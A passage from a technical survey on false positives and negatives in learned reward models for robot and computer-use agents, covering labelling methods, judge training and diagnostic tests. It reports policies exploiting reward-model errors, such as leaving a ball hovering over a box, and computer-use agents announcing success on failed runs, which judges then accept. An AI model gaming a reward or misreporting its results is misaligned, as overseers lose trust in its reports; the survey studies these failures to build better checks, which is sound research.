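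Choosing $\eta$ without labels is difficult. *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) points out that we can't choose the value with the lowest estimated loss, because setting $\eta=1$ and accepting every case brings that loss to zero. Validating on some labelled failures would solve this, but the method is meant to work without them. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020), which applies the method to robot rewards, sets $\eta=0.5$ throughout.

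Small errors in the share may be tolerable. When Kiryo and colleagues changed it by up to 20% in either direction on image and text datasets, underestimates generally did more harm than overestimates. On one image dataset, the highest value gave the best result. In reinforcement learning the errors are much larger, since the true share can start near zero and end near one. Xu and Denil suggested a running estimate or a schedule for $\eta$ but did not test either.

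### Ending successful attempts early

Early stopping ends an attempt soon after it succeeds, which reduces the number of successful states in the rollout buffer. Suppose a demonstration lasts 200 steps and the robot lifts the block at step 60, so 70% of the images show a lifted block. A policy that copies the demonstration perfectly produces the same 70%, and an ideal classifier gives the lifted-block images a score of 0.5. If each attempt ends at step 70, 10 of its 70 images, or 14%, show a lifted block. The ideal score for lifted-block images is then $0.7/(0.7+0.14)=0.83$.

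The remaining problem is knowing when to stop an attempt. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* restarts an attempt when the classifier's score has stayed above its median for the attempt so far for ten steps in a row. With this rule, policies reached human performance on all three cube tasks mentioned earlier. Stopping after a fixed number of steps could also work well, but no single number suited all three tasks.

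Like AGILE's discard rule, the score-based rule trusts the classifier's own scores, so it can also remove negatives that would correct the classifier's mistakes.

Even with early stopping, the classifier can use other cues to tell rollouts from demonstrations. When the researchers added two irrelevant blocks to the lifting task, the reward fell from about 165 to about 30 out of 200. The classifier had memorised the starting positions of the blocks in the 100 demonstrations. Performance improved greatly when the training attempts started from those same positions, so the classifier could no longer use them as a cue.

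The paper's full method adds a constraint for this. It takes the first ten images of each demonstration and rollout, which contain almost no task behaviour. When the classifier correctly identifies the source of at least half of these images, training reverses its loss on them. With this constraint, the reward on the task with extra blocks was about 180. The full method also reached expert level on all four other tasks, while early stopping alone did worse on each of them and failed completely on an insertion task.

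### What each remedy requires

The remedies differ mainly in what the user must know beforehand. Instruction swaps require the least knowledge about the policy, but they need a varied set of instructions. BabyAI meets that condition better than a dataset with thousands of overlapping household instructions.

| Remedy | What it must know | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle Filtering | Whether each rollout succeeded | Cues that separate demonstrations from rollouts |
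| AGILE's discard rule | The success share, and roughly correct scores | Near-successful failures that it discards |
| Agent Fake Conditioning | Several distinct instructions | Overlapping instructions, cues that separate demonstrations from rollouts, unfinished attempts at the right task |
| Expert Fake Conditioning | Several distinct instructions | Overlapping instructions, behaviour that no demonstration contains |
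| Done Detector, as an addition | When each demonstration completes the task | Failures that don't resemble an unfinished demonstration |
| Positive-unlabelled learning | The success share | False positives if the assumed share is too high, missed successes if it is too low |
| Early stopping | When an attempt has succeeded | Cues in the remaining images, mistakes that trigger an early stop |

The Done Detector's requirement is easy to meet in BabyAI, where the simulator marks when the task is completed, but harder with robot recordings that continue after success.

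Some of these methods should compensate for each other's weaknesses when combined. For example, Agent Fake Conditioning could take its rollouts from attempts that end early, and the constraint on early images could remove the lighting cue that instruction swaps leave in place. Nobody appears to have tested these combinations.

### Evidence from larger models and robots

There seems to be no controlled test of Oracle Filtering or Fake Conditioning on large models or real robots. The evidence for them comes from small grid worlds, and the evidence for positive-unlabelled learning and early stopping comes from simulated robot tasks without instructions. But false negatives are still a problem in recent work on larger systems.

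*Escaping the Verifier* found that a critic which judges one answer at a time becomes unreliable as the language-model policy approaches the expert, because the critic can then only guess the correct label. The paper therefore has the critic compare two answers and allows it to call a tie. On mathematics problems, the critic receives 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0 for picking the other and 0.55 for calling a tie, so a tie gives it a higher expected reward whenever its chance of being right is below 55%. The policy receives 0.6 for a tie, so an answer as good as the expert's gets a steady reward instead of 0 or 1 at random.

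A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 41.3% accuracy with this paired critic and 36.9% with one that judged answers separately, each with an uncertainty of about two points. Training on a true check of the answers reached 50.9%. Comparing the two critics doesn't isolate the effect of false negatives, because the paired critic also receives a reference answer that the other lacks.

Work on vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take images and an instruction, still uses unfiltered rollouts. *TAD* (2026) trains a student policy with a classifier that separates the student's behaviour from a teacher's. It softens the labels to 0.9 for the teacher and 0.1 for the student, so an ideal classifier never outputs less than 0.1, and the reward, which is the logit of that output, never falls below −2.2. This limits the damage from a cue that identifies the student, but the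 student's successful rollouts still get the student label. *TAD* notes that the reward measures likeness to the teacher, not success at the task.

*CounterAlign* (2026) is closer to combining rollouts with instruction swaps. It gives a vision-language-action model two classifiers. One separates expert actions from the policy's actions, and the other trains on relabelled examples. The first is sensitive to even slight deviations from the expert's actions, so a successful attempt with slightly different movements can still score low.

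For some purposes, successful rollouts are the right negatives. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains a language model with a program that checks its answers and a classifier that compares them with human ones. The classifier's score counts only if the answer passes the check, so the researchers train the classifier only on answers that passed, which is the reverse of Oracle Filtering. Failed answers would teach it to detect obvious mistakes, which the program already does. The classifier judges style, so a correct answer that doesn't read like a person's is a true negative.

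## Failures labelled by people or checking programs

A label from a person or a checking program shows whether a rollout succeeded, independently of the reward model. This matters most when the model gives the rollout a high score, because a ball in the red box and a ball hanging over it can both score 0.95.

AGILE's discard rule drops both the hanging ball and the success. With a label, we can keep the hanging ball as a negative and use the success as a positive, which gives it a gradient of only 0.05.

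Most rollouts aren't worth labelling, because confirming that a low-scored attempt failed would change almost nothing. In the earlier buffer of 100 states, a person could resolve every important case by labelling the 15 highest-scored states, which were the five hanging balls and the ten successes.

### Asking about the highest-scored states

*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* turned this idea into a training method in 2019, for one task at a time and without instructions. The user supplied pictures of the finished task, and a classifier trained on them provided the policy's reward. At fixed intervals, the algorithm showed the user an image of the state with the highest predicted success among those visited since the last query. The user said whether it showed success, and the algorithm added the labelled image to the training set and updated the classifier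 before the policy continued.

The real-robot runs used only 25 to 75 queries each, although a run visits tens or hundreds of thousands of states. The researchers also tried querying the states on which the classifier was least certain, a common choice in other work, but this gave worse results. They explain that the reward doesn't need to be accurate everywhere but does need to avoid false positives, which can occur only at states with high scores.

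With one to four hours of practice, robots learned to push a mug onto a coaster, put a book on a shelf and drape a cloth over an object. One version of the method also used unlabelled policy states as negatives, as Fu, Singh and colleagues had done. That earlier method typically needed around 50,000 goal images. The queries replaced most of them, because each "yes" added a new positive example.

If the algorithm asks only about high-scoring arrangements, it will probably never show the user a correct one that scores 0.14, so the model will continue to miss that success. Keeping the number of queries low is also harder with many instructions. Fifty answers are manageable for one task, but a thousand instructions would need 50,000 unless the labels for one instruction also improve the scores for others.

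### Training on failures that the judge accepted

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar selection to agents that operate ordinary computer software. The record of a run contains screenshots, the agent's clicks and typing, and its written reasoning. The judge is an instruction-conditioned reward model that takes the instruction and this record and outputs a yes-or-no answer on whether the agent completed the task.

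In a first test, 27 existing vision-language models judged 1,019 runs that people had labelled, 579 of them as failures. False positives outnumbered missed successes three to one, and in two thirds of all errors the judge accepted an unfinished task. The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account. Removing the agent's text changed 22.7% of verdicts, while changing the selection of screenshots changed only 5–7%. A failed run that ends with the agent announcing success is therefore a natural hard negative.

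Sun and colleagues then trained their own judges, OS-Shepherd, in two stages. For the first stage, they deliberately collected many failed runs and had several strong AI judges label every run. They kept a run only if nearly all the judges agreed, which left about 96,600 training examples, 41% of them failures. Each model learned to reproduce a judge's reasoning and verdict.

For the second stage, they looked for runs where the trained judge's most likely answer was wrong but some of its randomly sampled answers were right. They selected about 3,100 runs, mostly failures that the judge had accepted, and included some ordinary successes so that the judge wouldn't learn to reject everything. Reinforcement learning then gave the judge a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0.1 for a wrong one in the right format.

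The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on successes and on failures, before this training and after both stages. The hard set contains 284 runs, and the human annotators disagreed on most of them.

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Hard successes accepted | Hard failures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, before training | 98.9 | 59.9 | 97.7 | 14.1 |
| 9B, after both stages | 86.6 | 86.0 | 66.3 | 57.6 |
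| 35B, before training | 92.4 | 74.5 | 83.7 | 36.9 |
| 35B, after both stages | 85.0 | 86.2 | 68.6 | 60.1 |

For the smaller judge, the false-positive rate fell from 40% to 14%, while the share of missed successes rose from 1% to 13%. This is probably a good trade for reinforcement learning, given the evidence that false positives do more damage. But some of the drop in false positives came only from the judge rejecting more runs. On the hard set, the average of the two success rates rose by six points, from 55.9% to 61.9%. Sun and colleagues attribute most of the gain in accuracy to the first stage, and found that the second stage changed which errors the judge made more than how many it made.

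The method for choosing training runs also excludes some of the most deceptive failures. If the judge accepts a failed run in every sampled answer, reinforcement learning has no correct answer to reward, so the run never enters the second stage. People labelled only the benchmark. AI judges labelled the training data, and they tend to make mistakes on the same runs, so a failure that all of them accept enters the training set as a success.

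The smaller judge also rejected far more failures than general models of the same family on two independent benchmarks, so it had learned more than patterns specific to its own test set. These results all concern verdicts on recorded runs and don't show how an agent would behave after training on those verdicts.

### Learning from failures without scoring them

A failure label doesn't record how much of the task the robot completed. If the arm carries a ball halfway and drops it, its progress might be 0.5 just before the drop, but the right value afterwards is debatable. Annotating every frame is expensive, which is why many progress models are trained without failures.

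Robometer uses comparisons, so nobody has to decide whether a failed attempt deserves a score of 0.2 or 0.6. A demonstration of the same task should rank higher in either case. In training, the model receives an instruction and two videos, such as a demonstration and a failed attempt. It outputs the probability $q$ that the demonstration is the better one, and its loss is $-\log q$.

The model outputs the comparison separately from the progress score, which serves as the reward. A failed trajectory without a progress label therefore affects the reward only through the parts of the network that the two outputs share. To test whether this indirect route works, Liang and colleagues trained one version on progress alone, a second with added comparisons that used rewound videos and recordings of other tasks, and a third that also compared failed trajectories.

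The table shows how well the final progress scores ranked attempts of different quality, and the average score difference between successes and failures. The simulated test used tasks not in the training data, and the real-world test used new scenes from three institutions.

| Training | Ranking, simulated | Score difference, simulated | Ranking, real | Score difference, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
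| Progress only | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With failed trajectories too | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The ranking measure is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If there are no ties, a score of 0.31 means the model ordered about 66% of pairs correctly, 0.54 about 77% and 0.64 about 82%.

Real failures helped on both tests, but comparisons that didn't use them produced more of the improvement on the real scenes. The failures mattered more in simulation. The simulated training set had 1,929 failures and 1,709 successes from the same family of tasks as the test, so its failures probably resembled the test failures more closely than those in the million-trajectory collection did.

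In successful videos, the scores followed time about equally well in all three versions (0.93 to 0.95 on the real scenes). Tests on successful videos alone would therefore not have shown that the failures made a difference.

Fine-tuning on failures works better if the model has already learned to compare attempts. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer on about 11,000 trajectories of robot failures and corrections, which raised its ranking score on that data from 0.44 to about 0.80. The general vision-language model they had built Robometer from reached no more than 0.10 after the same fine-tuning.

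They also used Robometer to train a robot arm, both to provide the reward and to decide when an attempt had succeeded. On a one-stage task, the policy's success rate rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes. With RoboReward in the same role, it reached 55%. RoboReward often gave full reward for handling the wrong object, which ended attempts too early and reinforced the mistake.

Robometer has not eliminated wrong-object failures. On a drawer-opening task, *CriticHack* found that policies trained with Robometer opened the right drawer more often, but produced 9.2 percentage points more wrong-object failures than policies trained with the true reward. Robometer's million training trajectories include failures, but may contain too few of this kind.

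### How much detail the label needs

Tian and colleagues compared three reward models with human judgements of real robot attempts. The models were ReWiND, GVL (which prompts a general vision-language model to estimate progress), and a version of the progress model Robo-Dopamine. For each pair of attempts at the same task, they checked whether the reward model and the human evaluator preferred the same attempt, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing.

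The three models agreed with people on 72–77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects. Agreement fell to the low or middle 60s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position, and to 52–62% for using tools. In one failed attempt, a robot poured nuts from a cup and spilled some beside the plate, but the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. The arm's movement looked like progress, and the mistake was visible only in the position of the nuts.

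They then added failures to GVL's prompt, without retraining the model, and varied how much information came with each failure:

- Written descriptions of common failures, based on the human evaluators' comments, barely helped.
- Adding video of the failures improved agreement by about 8 points on simple tasks, where the mistakes were usually easy to see. It didn't help with tool use.
- Adding a score for every moment of the failed attempt improved agreement by about 10 points even on pouring and tool use.

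GVL, not people, produced the moment-by-moment scores. Tian and colleagues ran it ten times on a pair of attempts and kept a set of scores that ranked the pair as the human evaluator had. They then used the scores of the worse attempt as the example. A single human preference was therefore enough to select a detailed penalty trace, but the penalty is not guaranteed to begin at the right moment. The examples also came from the same tasks as the test, so the results don't show whether failures on one task improve judgement on another.

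Thiruvenkadam and colleagues also put failures in GVL's prompt, with one overall score per attempt, and found almost no improvement from any source of failures. They used an older language model and different tasks, but their result fits the idea that an overall score gives the model too little information. If an attempt gets 0.4, the model still has to work out which moment lowered the score.

*RoboFailAtlas* tests more detailed labels by training on them. Its dataset contains 85,969 failures and 38,385 successes from a robot policy attempting 85 simulated tasks. The simulator checked the outcome of every attempt. For 29,500 attempts, a multimodal AI model also marked each mistake, when it happened, which requirement remained unmet and whether the robot recovered. These annotations agreed with a human reference 82% of the time, compared with 92.5% agreement between two human annotators.

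The reward model predicts progress $\hat A$, final success $\hat T$ and the kind of failure. At evaluation point $k$, the policy receives

$$r_k=(\hat A_k-\hat A_{k-1})+d_k\hat T_k-p^{\text{type}}_k-d_k\,p^{\text{out}}_k ,$$

where $d_k$ is 1 at the end of the attempt and 0 before it. The term $p^{\text{type}}$ is a penalty for a mistake such as losing the grip, and $p^{\text{out}}$ is a penalty for requirements still unmet at the end. If the arm drops the ball and predicted progress falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the policy loses 0.2 for the lost progress and pays a further penalty for the drop.

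The table gives average success over five simulated tasks, with 100 test scenes each.

| Reward used in training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 38.0% |
| Simulator's own success signal | 40.8% |
| Learned progress and success | 40.0% |
| Learned progress and success, with failure penalties | 50.6% |

A reward based on progress and success labels worked no better than the simulator's signal, even though the model trained on those labels was very accurate on held-out attempts. Results improved only when the reward used the failure labels. More frequent feedback doesn't explain the improvement, because the progress reward also gave feedback throughout the attempt. Nor do better progress estimates, because the model that also predicted failures had a slightly larger progress error (0.096 against 0.086).

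These conditions favour detailed labels because the reward model had trained on the same simulated platform, and the failures came from the same kind of policy that the reward was then used to improve. The penalties may be less reliable in a new setting, and a wrong penalty discourages correct behaviour.

Different mistakes probably need different labels. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* suggests progress targets that can decrease, labels for the cause of a failure, and labels for broken constraints that the robot's movement doesn't reveal. A decreasing target suits the dropped ball, but it is less useful for the ball in the blue box, where the robot lost no progress because it never made the right kind.

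### Which failures to collect

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues compared four ways to obtain labelled failures for five tabletop tasks. In the most expensive, an operator guides a robot arm by hand through a mistake, puts the objects back, and records the arm repeating the movement. Recording a policy's attempts costs roughly half as much per attempt, but nobody controls which mistakes occur. A person can also act out the failures with their own hands, without a robot.

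Rebuilding the scene in a simulator from one successful demonstration takes the least effort per failure. A program then replays the demonstration with an added error, such as a missed grip, an early release or a stop halfway. The program also labels each replay, giving 0.2 credit for each of five milestones reached in order.

One study adapted Robometer with failures from each source and used each version to train a robot policy on three tasks. Average success was 40% with the original Robometer and between 60% and 73.3% with the adapted versions. Hand-guided failures gave the best result, but each average rests on only 60 trials, so the ranking of the sources is uncertain. The failures that were easier to collect did well enough that the extra work of collecting the others is hard to justify.

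It is less certain that the failures caused the improvement. Every adapted model also trained on successful demonstrations of the same tasks, and no model used for policy training was adapted using those successes alone. Some of the gain may therefore come from adapting to the robot, camera and objects.

Collecting more failures didn't always help. Ten policy rollouts per task improved Robometer's rankings about as much as five hand-guided trajectories, but twenty rollouts made the rankings worse than they were without any adaptation. Adding simulated failures also stopped helping after about ten per task. Longer training could be the cause, since training time increased with the amount of data.

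A fixed labelling budget also means choosing between covering many tasks and covering a few well. *RoboFailAtlas* kept the number of training trajectories at 4,739 and spread them over 10, 25 or 50 tasks. With 50 tasks instead of 10, the average progress error over all 50 tasks fell from 0.176 to 0.126. On the original ten tasks it rose from 0.120 to 0.139, because each had fewer examples. The wider spread seems better for a general reward model, but it wastes labels if the robot will do only ten tasks.

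### The case against collecting failures

Labelling failures takes a lot of time even when no robot is involved. People took roughly 800 hours to label the 1,019 runs in *OSReward*, including repeated checks, or about 47 minutes per run. No collection is ever complete, because a new instruction can bring new ways to fail. The 36 types of failure in *RoboFailAtlas*, for example, come from 85 tasks and one kind of policy. Critics therefore argue that money is better spent on methods that don't depend on examples of failure.

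Engineers could instead estimate the reward model's uncertainty. They could train several models and withhold the reward when the models' scores disagree, or lower the score for behaviour unlike anything in the training data. A ball rolling off the table would then earn no reward, even though no recording shows it. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that such methods have reduced overconfidence in reward models for language.

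But without failures, as they point out, nobody can calibrate the false-positive rate. A more basic problem is that unfamiliar behaviour is not the same as failed behaviour. In every successful recording, the ball hangs over the red box just before the gripper opens, so a policy that stops there looks familiar even though it has failed. A policy that finds a new but valid way to set the ball down looks unfamiliar and would lose its reward. Uncertainty estimates can still flag unfamiliar behaviour, but they can't replace a judgement about whether the task is done.

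Another proposal is to base rewards on formal rules that a program can check. These rules can be written in a language such as Signal Temporal Logic, which states conditions on measurements over time. A user could require that the ball stay inside the red box for two seconds and that the gripper never touch a nearby bowl. Such a rule needs no training examples and is easier to debug than a neural network. Simulators already use similar checks, which let *RoboFailAtlas* label more than 100,000 attempts.

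Outside a simulator, the program first has to locate the ball and the bowl. Someone also has to write a rule for every instruction, which is the work learned rewards were meant to remove. Written checks can be wrong too. Sun and colleagues found that even the best AI judges disagreed with existing checking programs on about a quarter of desktop tasks, and they think some of the errors are in the programs. Tian and colleagues see formal checks as a complement to learned rewards. A checker that works for a few tasks can label failures for a model that has to handle many more.

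The strongest challenge comes from Dream2Reward, the learned reward that needs no negatives because it compares the scene's actual change with a predicted one. Zhang and colleagues trained it on successful robot recordings and videos of people handling objects, and each comparison covers half a second. Let $a$ be the cosine of the angle between the two changes, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for the opposite one. Let $m$ be the size of the smaller change divided by the size of the larger. With the published settings, the score is

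$$a\,m-0.3\,(1-m),$$

limited to the range from −1 to 1. A change with the right direction and size scores 1. If the direction is right but the change is only half as large as predicted, the score is $0.5-0.15=0.35$. At a tenth of the predicted size, as when the robot is nearly stuck, it is $0.1-0.27=-0.17$.

An attempt can lose reward as soon as it goes wrong, even if the image still resembles a late stage of the task. On 400 real robot trajectories, Dream2Reward's average score separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.95, meaning that a random success scored above a random failure 95% of the time. Robometer, which was trained on failures, reached 0.93. Without the instruction, Dream2Reward's AUC fell to 0.80.

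This test is easier than it looks. Of the 234 successes, 200 were human demonstrations, while all 166 failures came from a policy. Suppose a model could recognise human control perfectly but had no idea whether a policy's attempt had succeeded. It would get every comparison with a human demonstration right and half of the others, for an AUC of

$$\frac{200}{234}\times 1+\frac{34}{234}\times 0.5=0.93 .$$

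That equals Robometer's result and nearly equals Dream2Reward's. A test on the policy's 34 successes and 166 failures alone would be much more informative.

The policy results are better evidence. Zhang and colleagues used each reward to label a fixed set of demonstrations and policy attempts, then used the labels to improve a robot policy on four tasks. The policy succeeded in 34.5% of 200 trials with Dream2Reward, 28% with Robometer and 17% with neither. Dream2Reward did better than Robometer on all four tasks, though the overall difference of 13 successes in 200 trials could still be due to chance. On two simulated tasks, policies trained from scratch with Dream2Reward also succeeded nearly every time.

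A reward trained without failures can at least compete with one trained on many. But it can penalise a valid alternative, because it makes a single prediction for each situation. If the ball could go around an obstacle on either side and the model predicts the left, a policy that goes right gets a lower score. Its predictions may also be unreliable after a serious mistake, since successful recordings rarely show what to do once the ball is on the floor. Developers still need labelled failures to test such a reward. Zhang and colleagues could measure the separation between successful and failed attempts only because someone had marked 166 attempts as failed.

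## Tests of what the trained reward wrongly accepts

Knowing a reward model's negatives helps predict its mistakes, but only testing can confirm them. The tests require just the finished model, some recordings and the correct answers, so they work whatever the source of the negatives.

| Test | Example | Correct result | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of every video against every instruction | The red-box video with "open the drawer" | High scores only for matching pairs | The model doesn't identify the task |
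| Minimally changed instruction | "Red" becomes "blue" | The score falls | The model overlooks part of the wording |
| Early-stopped video | The video ends with the ball in the air | The score stays below that of a finished task | The model rewards unfinished work |
| Ranked attempts | A drop, a ball hanging over the box, a placement | Better attempts score higher | The model rewards resemblance to success |
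| Hidden input | No instruction, or only the first frame | The model can't tell which pairs match | The model relies on a shortcut |

### Task identity and wording

A grid needs a person to mark the matching cells first, since "put the ball in a box" is true of both the red-box and the blue-box video. Suppose a model produces these scores:

| Video | "Put the ball in the red box" | "Put the ball in the blue box" | "Open the drawer" |
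|---|---|---|---|
| Ball lands in red box | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Ball lands in blue box | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Drawer opens | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Matching pairs average 0.85 and the others 0.31, which looks good. But the model is not matching the colour in the instruction to the box in the video. For two videos $v_1, v_2$ and their instructions $c_1, c_2$, we can check this with

$$\Delta=S(v_1,c_1)+S(v_2,c_2)-S(v_1,c_2)-S(v_2,c_1).$$

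If the score is one number for the video plus another for the instruction, $\Delta$ is zero. For the two boxes, $\Delta$ is $0.90+0.75-0.85-0.80=0$. For the red box and the drawer, it is 1.70. An average over a large grid can hide the zero for the two boxes because most of the grid's cells are as easy as the drawer.

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), Huang and colleagues ran an early set of tests that made small changes to matching pairs of instructions and trajectories. They adapted CLIP to three simulated worlds and used the similarity between its encodings of the behaviour and the instruction as the reward. They then negated the instruction, reversed the trajectory, or joined two tasks and changed their order or omitted one in only one half of the pair. The altered pairs still got high scores, even though the models had trained on similar pairs as hard negatives.

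One of these alterations is a doubtful negative, because if the video shows two tasks and the instruction asks only for the first, the agent has arguably done what was asked and more. The tests also included rephrased instructions, which should leave the score unchanged. Without these, a model that lowers its score for any unfamiliar wording would seem to pass.

### Early stops, extra steps and mismatches

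*ProgressCompass* (Zhang et al., September 2026) tested progress models on 15 held-out negatives. Its system combines an unchanged Robometer with general-purpose vision-language models. One model identifies the current step, Robometer scores only the frames since that step began, and another model checks that the step is finished before the system moves on. On 120 recordings of long tasks, this reduced Robometer's mean error from 25.4 to 9.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

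The negatives break the match between instruction and video in three directions:

- **Early stop:** the video ends before the task does, so the correct score is the progress made so far. The mean deviation was 50.3 points for TOPReward, 32.7 for Robometer and 7.3 for ProgressCompass.
- **Extra steps:** the instruction omits some of the steps in the video, so the final score should be 100. ProgressCompass deviated by 15.8 points and the other models by 24.0 to 40.2.
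- **Mismatch:** the instruction comes from an unrelated domain, so the score should stay at zero. ProgressCompass never rose above zero, while ProgressLM deviated by 25.4 points, TOPReward by 32.5 and Robo-Dopamine by 49.1.

VLAC, another progress model, also scored a perfect 0.0 on the mismatches. But it ended at −63.8 with the correct instruction, so it was not detecting the mismatch. A model that always outputs zero would also pass this test, so each negative needs a matching positive.

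The comparison with Robometer is informative because both systems use the same weights. Still, Robometer's error of 32.7 is not far above its ordinary 25.4 on these long tasks, so early stopping accounts for only part of that error.

The set-up probably disadvantaged two of the other models. Zhang and colleagues rescaled each TOPReward curve to run from 0 to 100, so even a video that stops halfway scores 100 at some point. They gave Robo-Dopamine the last frame of each video as its goal image, so every video reaches its goal. A score that rises steadily from 0 to 100 averages 50, close to Robo-Dopamine's 49.1 on the mismatches.

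Zhang and colleagues tested their own system on only fifteen negatives, about five per direction. The results show that these errors occur, but the sample is too small to estimate how often.

### Why a clock can pass the usual test

Many evaluations of progress models report value-order correlation, the correlation between score and time on successful videos. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026), for example, calculates it only on successes that needed no retry and tests failures separately.

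A clock that outputs $t/T$ has a correlation of exactly 1 with time on every success. It also gives a dropped ball a final score of 1, but the correlation is unaffected because it is calculated only on successes. The correlation also ignores the level of the score. A score that rises steadily from 0.90 to 0.99 over a video has a perfect correlation with time, although a cut-off of 0.85 would accept the first frame.

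*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robot attempts, labeled with what the robot had achieved at each moment. The table compares some of the evaluators with a clock. The last column combines the share of real losses of progress that an evaluator detects with the share of its reported losses that are real. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Correlation with time on successes | Detection of lost progress (F1) |
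|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | 0 |
| Robometer 4B | 0.832 | 0.214 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.807 | 0.072 |
| RynnValue 4B | 0.459 | 0.235 |

Plain accuracy is misleading here too. Nine in ten changes in the benchmark are increases, so a model that always answers "up" is right about 90% of the time, while the most accurate evaluator reached 86.5%.

Correlation with time can even penalise a correct model. Suppose a robot drops an object and recovers, and the true progress in ten successive frames ranks 1, 2, 4, 6, 5, 3, 7, 8, 9, 10. A model that follows this progress exactly has a rank correlation of 0.92 with time, while a model that outputs only the elapsed time has a correlation of 1.

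*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's scores with a target that falls during marked mistakes and rises again afterwards. The benchmark has 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels and medicine bottles, 263 of which contain mistakes. Every recording ends in success, so the benchmark tests whether the score drops at the right time but not whether the model accepts an attempt that ends in failure.

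The test set also contains few mistakes. Only one of the 196 parcel recordings and 25 of the 120 bottle recordings include any. On the bottle recordings, Wang and colleagues' model had an average error of 3.3 points out of 100, against 3.5 for SARM, an earlier progress model. SARM ordered the frames better, however (0.978 against 0.959). Mistakes take up about 3% of the annotated bottle frames, so these averages mostly measure ordinary progress. Reporting the error on the mistake frames separately would be more useful.

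### Ranking attempts of different quality

The clock fails when the test includes unsuccessful attempts, as ReWiND's ranking of policy rollouts did. The most useful failures to include are near-successes. Lee and colleagues found that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 wrongly gave the top score of 5 to a robot that was still holding the toy monkey above the towel. It also missed a success, giving only 2 to a robot that had opened the drawer.

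The test should also cover different kinds of failure. Liang and colleagues separate irreversible mistakes (such as spills), stalled attempts, and competent behaviour that violates the instruction. A model can rank most attempts correctly and still miss one of these kinds. Zhang and colleagues, who developed Dream2Reward, observed that progress scores often stay high when an attempt fails after most of the task looks done.

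The survey measured how often a failed attempt scored at least as high as the median completed attempt at the same task. The failed attempts included movements that did not have the required effect and violations of the instruction, such as using the wrong object. Few failed attempts scored that high with Robometer, but half or more did with TOPReward, VLAC-8B and VLAC-Cut.

VLAC-Cut was nevertheless the best specialised model at detecting lost progress from a single camera. RoboReward was the worst specialised model at detecting lost progress, but the top tenth of attempts by its final score contained about twice the usual share of full successes. It may therefore be good enough for selecting recordings, but a policy that gets a reward at every step needs a score that falls when something goes wrong.

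### Hiding the instruction or the later frames

We can test for shortcuts by replacing the instruction with a blank. The cleanest version of this test takes two videos from the same scene and pairs each with both videos' instructions, so that half of the pairs match. Without the instruction, no model can classify these pairs with more than 50% accuracy. If a model's accuracy barely falls when we remove the instruction, the model wasn't using the instruction.

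Results on ordinary successes and failures are harder to interpret, because a drop or a stall looks bad under almost any instruction. Dream2Reward's AUC of 0.80 without the instruction, for example, doesn't prove that the full model ignores instructions.

We can hide everything but the first frame by repeating that frame for the length of the video. A progress score should then stay near zero. If it climbs, the score depends on the number of frames, and if it starts high, the model is probably rewarding the scene. A success classifier should give the same score to a success and a failure that begin identically when both videos are altered this way.

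No evaluator in the survey could signal that it had too little evidence to judge. Most evaluators that compared pairs of images still output progress when the camera did not show the task at all.

### When false positives cost more than missed successes

Huang and colleagues also measured how reward errors affect a policy. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, they replaced the learned reward with simulated rewards whose errors they could control. Most agents also received an exploration bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The table shows how often each agent reached the exit and how much reward it collected during training.

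| Instruction reward | Exploration bonus | Reached the exit | Reward over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 100% | 0.550 |
| Perfect | Yes | 100% | 0.608 |
| Also pays a little near the right places | Yes | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Pays for steps in any order | Yes | 16.7% | 0.051 |
| None | No | 0% | All runs failed |
| Perfect | No | 100% | 0.287 |

With the bonus, the agent did worse under either kind of false positive than with no instruction reward. When the reward ignored the order of steps, the agent kept trying to walk to the door without first getting the key. Huang and colleagues treat having no instruction reward as the extreme case of missed successes, and conclude that false positives do more harm than missed successes.

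But missing every success was harmless only because that agent could also learn from the exploration bonus. Without the bonus, the agent with no instruction reward never reached the exit, and the one with a perfect reward always did.

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues either removed a percentage of the correct rewards or added small false ones over the same percentage of the map. The false rewards did more harm, but the comparison isn't quite equal, because a tenth of the map may offer far more chances for error than a tenth of the correct rewards.

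A good validation score also did not guarantee that their learned rewards would help an agent. In the survival game *Crafter*, 98% of the validation pairs that one model accepted were correct, yet the agent trained with it scored 10.8, against 16.8 for an agent without an instruction reward. Some of this loss probably came from the instructions, which did not cover events such as a zombie attack. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks, in which true rewards are very rare, may exaggerate the harm of false positives.

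A short calculation shows where the extra harm comes from. Let $p$ be the policy's success rate, $h$ the probability that the model rewards a success, and $f$ the probability that it rewards a failure. The expected reward is

$$hp+f(1-p)=f+(h-f)\,p .$$

If $h$ and $f$ each stay constant across all behaviour and $h$ is larger than $f$, the policy always earns more by succeeding more often. Lowering $h$ by 0.1 then weakens the average learning signal exactly as much as raising $f$ by 0.1.

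False positives and false negatives affect the policy differently when they depend on what the policy does. If the reward model rewards a ball hanging over the box 95% of the time and a correct placement 90% of the time, the policy earns the most reward by leaving the ball hanging. If the model rejects one correct placement but accepts another, the policy can switch to the accepted one.

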